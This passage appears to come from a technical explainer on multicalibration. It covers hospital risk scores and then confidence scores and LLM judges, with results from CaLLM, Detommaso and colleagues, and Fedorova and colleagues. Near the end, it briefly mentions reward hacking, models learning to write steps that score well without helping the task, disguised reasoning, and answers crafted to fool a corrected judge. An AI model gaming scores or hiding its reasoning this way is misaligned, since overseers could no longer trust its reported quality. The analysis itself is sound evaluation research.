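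Wu and colleagues extend multicalibration to some changes of this kind by letting the tests depend on the outcome as well as the features. For each population of interest, the tests must include the ratio of the frequency of every combination of features and outcome in that population to its frequency in the calibration data. If the predictor passes with an average squared error of at most α, no rule that maps each old score to a new one can lower the squared error in any of those populations by more than 2√α, which is 0.02 when α = 0.0001.

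Such a predictor may have to ignore useful information. At a second hospital, patients over 65 might have an event rate of 0.4 at the north clinic and 0.9 elsewhere, the reverse of the first hospital. A score of 0.65 for all older patients is calibrated at both hospitals if each has as many older patients at the north clinic as elsewhere. But the score no longer separates high-risk older patients from the others at either hospital.

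In other cases no suitable predictor exists. If the second hospital has the same mix of patients but a higher event rate for every kind of patient, no score based on the records can be calibrated at both hospitals. Even p* may violate tests that depend on the outcome. Wu and colleagues give the extreme example of a test function equal to the outcome itself, which a predictor could pass only by predicting every outcome perfectly.

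They also provide a correction algorithm, MC-Pseudolabel, and report that it outperforms existing methods on real data about poverty, income and power consumption. Their proof that it converges assumes the data are Gaussian. The method also needs data, or assumptions, about the changes it should withstand. Records from several hospitals or years can show which patterns have been stable so far, but a new treatment may break one of them.

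The remaining safeguard is to collect new labelled cases and repeat the audit. Twenty new patients would be enough to detect a fall from 0.9 to 0.45, but detecting a fall from 0.4 to 0.35 takes about 400 patients of that kind. The hospital continues to use the old scores until it knows the new patients' outcomes. If follow-up visits prevent events, those outcomes also understate the risk these patients would have had without the visits.

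## Correcting the scores that judge language models

A language model can write a fluent answer that is wrong, so companies often attach a score that estimates how likely the answer is to be correct, to be safe, or to be the one people prefer. This score is the base predictor. The input x is a prompt with its answer, y is 1 if the answer has the desired property, and the groups are kinds of prompts and answers. The correction changes only the score, whereas Zhang and colleagues' experiment changed the probabilities of the words.

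One way to get a score is to ask the model how confident it is. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* reports that such stated confidence is often high where accuracy is low. Another way is to ask the model whether the answer is correct and compare the probabilities p of its next word being "True" or "False":

f(x) = p(True) / (p(True) + p(False)).

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues found in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that raw scores based on repeated sampling are well calibrated on open-ended questions for models trained only to predict the next word. But a score that is right on average can still be too high for questions about academic citations and too low for questions about state capitals.

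### Finding groups of prompts

Prompts don't come with labels like the age and clinic in a patient's hospital record. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) create groups in two ways. They cluster prompts by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, or they ask a language model about each prompt, such as whether it concerns mathematics. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* also calibrates confidence within groups of questions and answers.

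The original algorithm overfitted, so Detommaso and colleagues made three changes:

- Each patch covers all members of a group who score below some value, or all who score above it, instead of those in one narrow range. More labelled cases then determine each patch.
- Because these sets contain many different scores, the patch fits a straight line to the log-odds instead of adding a constant.
- The algorithm stops when the next set is too small or the squared error on held-out data stops falling.

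Most of the improvement came from the larger sets. With the original narrow ranges, the straight-line patches did worse than constant ones on five of six data sets.

On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, the raw scores had an average squared error of 0.305 over four language models. The original algorithm reduced this to 0.252, and the revised one to 0.225. A single straight-line correction for all answers reached 0.228, so using groups reduced the error only slightly more.

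The MathQA results also show why the raw score is a weak baseline. It correctly classified 31% of answers as right or wrong, while four different corrections each classified exactly 77.8% correctly, with a squared error of about 0.173. Giving every answer a score of 0.22 would do equally well if 22% of the answers were right, since 0.22 × 0.78 is about 0.172. The corrected scores therefore seem to reflect that the models were usually wrong, but not which answers were right.

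### A judge that compares two answers

Developers often use a language model as a judge, which reads two answers to a prompt and predicts which one people would prefer. Judges may favour the answer they see first, the longer answer, or one written by a model from their own family. *A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) treats each of these biases as a calibration error within a group of comparisons. For example, when the first answer is much longer, a judge might give it an 80% chance of being preferred on average, while people prefer it only 65% of the time.

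The paper's method, CaLLM, uses the judge's stated confidence in the first answer as the base predictor. It subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's to remove what the answers have in common, then compresses the result to between 4 and 32 numbers. MCGrad, Meta's tree-based method, uses these numbers and the judge's confidence to look for patterns in the errors, without needing labels for which answer is longer or who wrote each one.

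This works only if the embeddings contain the right information. For a group G and a score range I, the paper proves that the remaining bias is at most

[ατ + Pr[I] · (λφ + ψχ)] / Pr[G and I].

The symbols have the following meanings:

- α is the tolerance of the correction, and τ is a noise scale of at most ½.
- λ is the typical size of the errors that the embeddings cannot predict.
- φ measures how much of the group membership the embeddings cannot predict.
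- ψ is the gap between the predictable part of the membership and the test function that stands in for it.
- χ limits the errors that the embeddings could still predict after the correction.

Because λ and φ are multiplied, a bias can disappear even if the embeddings don't reveal which pairs are in the group G, provided they reveal the errors. If they reveal neither, the bias can remain. Suppose the judge gives every pair 0.5, and people prefer the first answer in 60% of the pairs in G and 40% of the others. If G contains half the pairs and the embeddings carry no information about which pairs those are, λ is 0.1 and φ is 0.5. The bound is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, which equals the judge's bias on G.

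The bound is weaker for rare groups. With λ still at 0.1, a hidden group that makes up 5% of the pairs could have a bias of 0.44. If the correction also takes group membership as an input, φ and ψ become zero, and with α = 0.01 the limit for this group falls to about 0.02.

The theorem assumes that the corrected score passes every test in some class to within α. MCGrad doesn't guarantee this, so the experiments have to show how much bias is left.

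### When the judge becomes more accurate

A correction affects the judge's accuracy only when it moves a score across 0.5, which changes the judge's choice. Suppose this happens for 10% of pairs, and the corrected scores give the newly chosen answers an average probability of 0.6. If those scores are calibrated, the new choices are right 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the old ones. Accuracy over all pairs then rises by 0.1 × 0.2, or two percentage points.

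For approximate calibration, the paper proves that the gain in accuracy is at least

E[|2f*(x) − 1| · 1{the choice changed}] − 2α(τ₁ + τ₂),

where f* is the corrected score, and τ₁ and τ₂ are the noise scales for pairs where the judge originally chose the first answer and the second answer. The correction must be calibrated separately on these two sets, which resemble the separate audits in Kim and colleagues' do-no-harm theorem. The two noise scales add up to at most 0.71, so in the example accuracy is certain to rise if α is below about 0.014.

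### Tests against human preferences

The experiments used five data sets and Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta, as the judge. They fitted each correction on four fifths of the prompts and tested it on the rest. The table gives the error on Guy and colleagues' measure, in percentage points, for groups defined by answer length. The experiments compared the corrections with four methods designed to reduce particular biases, for example by asking the judge twice and swapping the order of the answers the second time.

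| Data set (pairs) | Raw judge | Best rival | CaLLM | CaLLM, given the groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU (73,900) | 22.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| ArenaExpl (53,800) | 16.2 | 10.1 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| PPE (10,200) | 16.1 | 10.7 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| RewardBench (3,000) | 13.1 | 7.6 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| MTBench (709) | 16.2 | 14.6 | 13.5 | 12.3 |

CaLLM had the lowest error in 11 of 14 comparisons across length, position and model family. The MTBench results are weak evidence, because the benchmark's test sets are so small that even a perfectly calibrated judge would show an error of about 10.

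Naming the groups helped most with length, even though trees could already identify the longer answer from the embeddings with about 92% accuracy. On PKU, the embeddings gave no information about the position groups, yet CaLLM lowered the position error from 12.3 to 2.8. This fits the theorem, under which a correction can remove errors without identifying the group.

Unlike CaLLM, the main competing methods don't learn from human preference labels. Platt scaling uses these labels to fit one curve for all pairs, so it is a fairer comparison for accuracy and log loss.

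| Data set | Accuracy: raw → Platt → CaLLM | Log loss: raw → Platt → CaLLM |
|---|---|---|
| PKU | 63% → 64% → 69% | 0.73 → 0.63 → 0.57 |
| ArenaExpl | 63% → 65% → 68% | 0.76 → 0.64 → 0.60 |
| PPE | 64% → 65% → 67% | 0.74 → 0.63 → 0.61 |
| RewardBench | 86% → 88% → 93% | 0.36 → 0.30 → 0.21 |
| MTBench | 79% → 80% → 81% | 0.49 → 0.43 → 0.41 |

On four of the five data sets, Platt scaling achieves more than half of the reduction in log loss. Most of the gain in accuracy requires CaLLM. Some of that gain may come from learning what people like rather than from removing the judge's biases, since MCGrad uses the answers' embeddings and the human choices. A classifier trained on the embeddings without the judge's score would have separated the two effects, but the paper doesn't include one.

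The method of Detommaso and colleagues barely improved on Platt scaling in these tests when its groups were made by clustering. A cluster of similar prompts and answers is unlikely to isolate the pairs in which the first answer is longer.

With a different judge, Qwen 2.5-7B, CaLLM had the lowest error in 10 of 12 comparisons. It can correct a judge whose internals are hidden, because a separate small model can supply the embeddings. With that model, CaLLM still beat the best rival in 10 of 14 comparisons, though the length errors were larger on every data set.

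All these results measure bias relative to human choices. If people themselves favour long answers regardless of quality, a calibrated judge will predict that preference, and the correction will not remove it.

### Using the model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) uses this text to find errors that topic groups miss. In one example, a score already corrected by topic gave 87 answers about computer security a 70% to 80% probability of being correct. The average score was 76% and 75% of the answers were correct, so the score looked calibrated. But where the reasoning had treated several answers as plausible, only 17 of 34 were correct, compared with 48 of the other 53.

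Fedorova and colleagues therefore add ten groups based on yes-or-no questions about the reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, corrects an earlier claim or checks a step independently. A second language model, Gemma4-31B, reads the reasoning and answers the questions. This can work as long as the reasoning differs, on average, between answers whose scores are too high and answers whose scores are too low, even if it isn't a faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

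Adding a group can make the scores less accurate. Suppose three equally common kinds of answer, A, B and C, are correct with probability 1, 0 and 0.6, and their scores are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. If the only group contains A and B, the original algorithm with a loose tolerance changes the scores to 1, 0 and 0.2. If we add a group containing all the answers, the largest available patch raises A and C together to 0.8, the score B already has. The remaining errors are within the tolerance, so the algorithm stops. The squared distance from the true probabilities is then 0.24, compared with 0.05 without the extra group.

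Fedorova and colleagues prove that adding new groups can lower the final error only if they allow a better patch at some step, or if the finished score is still miscalibrated on them. Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee a lower error, so the benefit has to be measured.

They tested the method on answers from Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, using its True/False score as the base predictor. The table gives squared errors on held-out questions. The second column, calculated from the share of correct answers, shows the error when every answer gets that share as its score.

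| Data set (answers correct) | Same score for all | Raw | Corrected without groups | Topics | Reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (83%) | 0.139 | 0.233 | 0.137 | 0.127 | 0.113 | 0.112 |
| MMLU-Pro (75%) | 0.186 | 0.359 | 0.184 | 0.163 | 0.141 | 0.139 |
| TriviaQA (62%) | 0.236 | 0.294 | 0.209 | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.163 |
| PopQA (21%) | 0.166 | 0.382 | 0.148 | 0.114 | 0.125 | 0.109 |

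The raw score is worse than a constant prediction on all four data sets. On MMLU and MMLU-Pro, even the score recalibrated without groups is barely better than a constant, so nearly all the useful information in the final score comes from the groups. Adding the reasoning groups to the topic groups lowers the error by 4.5% to 15% but doesn't consistently change calibration within topics.

Correcting by reasoning alone also improved calibration within topics, even though the algorithm had no information about the topics. On MMLU, the average squared calibration error in the worst topic fell from 0.061 to 0.029, about the same as after correction by topic. On PopQA it fell from 0.436 to 0.192, while correction by topic reduced it to 0.090. A company that needs reliable scores for medical questions should therefore still list medicine as a group.

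The gains depend on the model that answers the questions about the reasoning. Adding the reasoning groups lowered the error on MMLU by only about 2% with the smaller Qwen3-4B, compared with 11% with Gemma4-31B. The larger model may be better at recognising uncertainty, but it may also notice factual mistakes in the reasoning. Asking it directly whether each answer was correct would have helped to distinguish these explanations. A method that takes much less compute, measuring the length of the reasoning and counting words such as "perhaps" and "however", reduced the error on MMLU to 0.118, achieving more than half of the full improvement over topics.

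### Predicting unsafe answers

Fedorova and colleagues also applied the method to BeaverTails, a collection of requests and responses that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Here Qwen3-8B reasons about whether an existing response is safe, so the groups describe the checking model's reasoning.

Correction by topic lowered the squared error from 0.166 to 0.107. Adding the ten reasoning questions lowered it only to 0.106. Adding five more questions written for this task, including whether the reasoning describes a concrete way the response could cause harm, lowered it to 0.102. But with all fifteen questions, the calibration error in the worst topic was 0.106, compared with 0.068 after correction by topic alone. The estimates are noisy, but a company that cares most about one dangerous topic should not choose a correction by its overall error.

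The paper lists predicting reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how a task is graded instead of doing the task properly, as another possible use. The framework could in principle do this because it needs only a yes-or-no label for each case, but none of the experiments test it.

### When the score decides what people see

The correction itself doesn't change any answers, even wrong ones. The corrected score is reliable only on average within the listed groups, so it doesn't show whether a particular answer is correct.

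A company can improve what users see by using the score to add warnings or withhold answers. If 600 answers pass its threshold with an average score of 0.9, the company can expect about 60 of them to be wrong.

Choosing the best of several answers is riskier. Suppose half of all prompts are easy and half are hard, and the model writes ten answers to each. Every answer to an easy prompt scores 0.9, and 97% of them are correct. For each hard prompt, one answer scores 0.9 and nine score 0.2, but 20% are correct at either score. Ten elevenths of the answers that score 0.9 come from easy prompts, so 90% of all answers with that score are correct. Since 20% of the answers that score 0.2 are correct, the scores are calibrated. If the company shows only the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, every answer it shows scores 0.9, but only about 59% are correct because half of them now come from hard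 prompts.

The remedy is to fit the correction to the answers the company will show. Detommaso and colleagues did something similar. For each question, they took the answer with the highest raw score and calibrated that score.

Developers can also use corrected scores in training, which changes what the model writes. *SCRIBE* (2026) trains models to use tools, with a judge that gives each step of a task a score from 0 to 3. For each type of step, the method measures how often tasks succeed after each score, adjusts the scores to match, and uses the adjusted scores as rewards. The success rates measured before training may no longer apply once the model's behaviour changes. The model may also learn to write steps that score well without helping the task succeed. Fedorova and colleagues keep their scores out of training so that the model has no incentive to disguise its reasoning.

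### Groups and changes that nobody tested

CaLLM also reduced errors in groups that nobody had specified. In a test on 1,000 groups generated from embeddings of the prompts and answers, CaLLM typically halved the raw judge's largest error. But CaLLM also uses embeddings to make its corrections, so this test may miss groups that embeddings describe poorly.

Language is one kind of group worth checking separately. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) compared scores on mathematics problems in several languages. The calibration error of stated confidence differed widely between languages, but the error of the True/False score was similar across them, possibly because the question about correctness was always in English. CaLLM corrects stated confidence, and two of its data sets contain prompts in several languages, but the paper doesn't report results by language.

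Fedorova and colleagues tested what happens when the questions change by fitting corrections on each of their four question sets and applying them to the other three. The correction using topics and reasoning beat the raw score in 11 of 12 cases. The exception was the correction fitted on PopQA and applied to MMLU, where the squared error rose from 0.233 to 0.269. Correction by topic alone did much worse, with an error of 0.432. Only 21% of the PopQA answers were correct, compared with 83% on MMLU, so a correction fitted on PopQA makes the scores for MMLU much too low.

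Upgrading the language model could cause the same problem, since a correction fitted to a weak model would underrate the answers of a stronger one. Neither October 2026 paper tests this. Fedorova and colleagues always used the same model to write the answers, and the CaLLM experiments fitted a new correction for each judge. Replacing the model that answers the questions about the reasoning could also shift the scores, because it would change how the answers are grouped.

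The experiments also do not cover people who try to get high scores. Detommaso and colleagues warn that their guarantees apply only to prompts like those in the calibration set, not to prompts designed to defeat the score. A developer who knows how a corrected judge works could likewise search for answers it overrates. Such answers might be too rare in the calibration set for any audit to find.
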